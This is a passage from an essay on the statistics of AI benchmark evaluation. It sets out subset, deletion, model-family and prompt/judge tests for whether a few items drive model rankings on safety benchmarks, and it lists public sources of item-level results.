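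Two imaginary suites show why this test is needed. Each has 1,000 items that together give 30 units of information about a typical model, and the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 1. An ability estimate based on I units of information then correlates with true ability at

√(I / (1 + I))

In the redundant suite, the best 50 items hold 10 units and the other 950 hold 20. In the concentrated suite, the best 50 hold 29 and the other 950 hold 1.

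| Items used to rank the models | Redundant suite | Concentrated suite |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best 50 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Random 50, on average | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 950 left after deleting a random 50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 950 left after deleting the best 50 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

Both suites easily pass the subset test. In each, 5 percent of the items rank the models at 0.95 or better and beat random items by a wide margin, so an evaluator who ran only this test might report that 5 percent of the items determine each ranking. Only the last row distinguishes the suites. In the redundant suite, the 950 ordinary items rank the models slightly better than the best 50 do.

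The cumulative curve would also separate the two suites if the evaluator knew the true values, since the best 50 items hold 33 percent of the information in the redundant suite and 97 percent in the other. With fitted values, the curve might not separate them. If a fit without a prior overstated the top items' discrimination as badly as on AdvBench, the redundant suite's best 50 items would seem to hold about 128 units of information instead of 10, which would be 86 percent of the suite's apparent total.

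The deletion test can mislead if the shortened suite is compared with the full one, because the two share most of their items. Even if every result were a coin toss, scores on any 950 of 1,000 items would correlate at 0.97 with scores on all 1,000. A safer test is to split the items at random into two halves, delete the best items from one half, and compare the resulting ranking with the ranking on the other half. In the example, deleting the best 25 of 500 items this way would give a correlation of 0.92 for the redundant suite and 0.56 for the concentrated one. Deleting a random 25 would give 0.94 for both.

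On a benchmark where most models score near the maximum, evaluators should also compare informed deletion with random deletion from only the items on which models differ. If models differ on 100 of 1,000 items, deleting the 50 most informative removes half of those 100, while deleting 50 at random from the whole benchmark removes about five. Informed deletion would then change the rankings more even if all 100 were equally informative.

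A large drop compared with both kinds of random deletion is evidence of concentration. A small drop means the deleted items were somewhat better than the others, and no drop means the remaining items can replace them. Repeating the test with 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent of the items deleted is worthwhile because, if the core is 10 percent of the suite, deleting 1 percent removes at most a tenth of the core, and the rest of it might still rank the models well.

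If a few items determine a suite's rankings, someone has to read them to see what they measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examined one part of bAbI, an older test of simple deductions such as which animal a given animal fears. The items fell into groups by correct answer, with the 240 "sheep" items in one group and nearly all the "wolf" items in another. Models' results therefore depended partly on which animal they tended to name. A few such items could determine a ranking reliably without measuring deduction.

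### New families and newer models

A random split puts closely related models in both groups. Of the 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 36 are Alibaba's Qwen models, so holding out a random quarter would put about nine of them in the held-out group and leave 27 for calibration. An item that separates one generation of Qwen from another can then look informative in both groups. The evaluator should therefore repeat the subset and deletion tests, holding out one whole model family at a time. Grouping models only by company would miss some related models, because the cohort includes models from Nous Research, NVIDIA and DeepSeek that are built on Meta's Llama.

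*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports a weaker form of this check. Leaving out each of 17 developers in turn barely changed the items' estimated discrimination. When one of the five largest developers was left out, the new estimates correlated with the original ones at 0.988 or higher. So no single developer was responsible for the estimates, but most of the models were the same each time. The check also doesn't show how well the items would rank the models of the developer that was left out.

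The newest models need a separate test, with items calibrated only on older models. Studies that hold out the strongest models come close to this. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* calibrated on the weaker half or the weaker 70 percent of models and tested on the strongest 30 percent. A plain random sample did about as well as the weighting method that Zhang and colleagues had adapted, and beat every other method. This held for both rank correlations and score errors, so the failure on stronger models that Zhang and colleagues found for scores extends to rankings.

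*Zipbench* (2026), which introduces a method for compressing benchmarks, reports more encouraging results. Its short tests, calibrated on the weaker three quarters of the models, predicted the stronger models' scores with an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 3.9 for *tinyBenchmarks*. One regression-based method in the same comparison was off by 27.6 points, so the error depends heavily on the method. However, the comparison doesn't include a plain random sample, and it measures only errors in scores.

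If the chosen items are still more informative than other items on new model families and newer models, and deleting them still distorts the results unusually, the suite's dependence on a few items probably comes from the questions themselves. If both effects disappear, the items were informative only about the models used for calibration.

Single correlations are unreliable because these tests involve few models. If the true rank correlation is 0.90, a test on ten models could easily give a correlation from about 0.6 to 0.98. The evaluator should rank the same ten models by the chosen items and by the random ones, then compare the two correlations over many families.

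### Other prompts and judges

The last test repeats the runs with changes that should not affect the results. The evaluator identifies the informative items under one prompt and judge, then repeats the deletion test under another prompt and judge. The evaluator should also repeat some runs under exactly the original conditions to show how much the results vary by chance.

Parupudi's results from 26 configurations suggest starting with how the answer is read. Under the reference configuration, the 12 models answered 75 percent of the questions correctly on average. The share they answered correctly every time was 60 percent across the six orders of the options, 40 percent across the four prompt formats and 31 percent across the three ways of reading the answer, even though the last group had the fewest variants and so the fewest chances to turn a pass into a failure. Two of those three variants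 also removed the answer options from the prompt, so the drop isn't purely an effect of scoring.

On safety benchmarks with free-text replies, a judge scores the replies. Changing the judge takes little extra work, because a second judge can score the replies already collected. If the same items are influential under both judges, the evaluator can rule out one judge's errors as the reason. If different items are influential, the ranking may still depend on a few items under each judge, but nobody could identify them in advance. For changes of language or type of attack, the variance split described earlier is more informative than a search for single items.

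### Where to find item-level results

All of these tests require item-level results, but many benchmarks publish only averages. The table lists public sources of item-level results that would support at least part of the procedure.

| Source | Contents | Models | Suitable tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | Eight safety benchmarks, 5,067 items after cleaning | Up to 192 | Subset, deletion, new families |
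| HELM Safety | Four of the benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues analysed | 77 to 82 | Subset and deletion, with a strong prior |
| OpenEval | More than 160,000 items from many benchmarks | 11 to 252 per dataset | Subset and deletion on the larger datasets |
| Response matrices from *Fantastic Bugs*, as used by Ramprasath | Six benchmarks | 42 to 91 | Subset and deletion, with a strong prior |
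| Parupudi's records | 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 configurations | 12 | Other prompts, but too few models to estimate discrimination |

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, which accompanies the OpenEval archive, argues that publishing models' responses to individual items should be the norm. Every evaluation already produces these responses, but researchers usually discard them after calculating the average, so each group that wants to examine a benchmark has to collect and clean its own data. OpenEval stores the original question separately from the prompt the model received and records the model's settings, so later users can tell whether two sets of results are comparable.

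The paper answers two objections. The first is that published test items can more easily end up in training data. The paper argues that developers can filter out only the items they know about, and that item-level results help outsiders investigate suspected leaks. It also suggests withholding some items, restricting access to registered researchers, or releasing data after a delay, though it acknowledges that these safeguards are unproven. The second objection is that publishing takes extra work. Publishing stored responses requires no new runs, but somebody has to convert and check them, and a shared archive needs lasting funding.

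Publishing results is harder for safety benchmarks because a model's reply to a harmful request may contain dangerous instructions. But the subset, deletion and family tests need only a matrix of ones and zeros, with the models' names and a code for each item, which a developer could publish without revealing any prompts. Only the test with a second judge requires the replies themselves.
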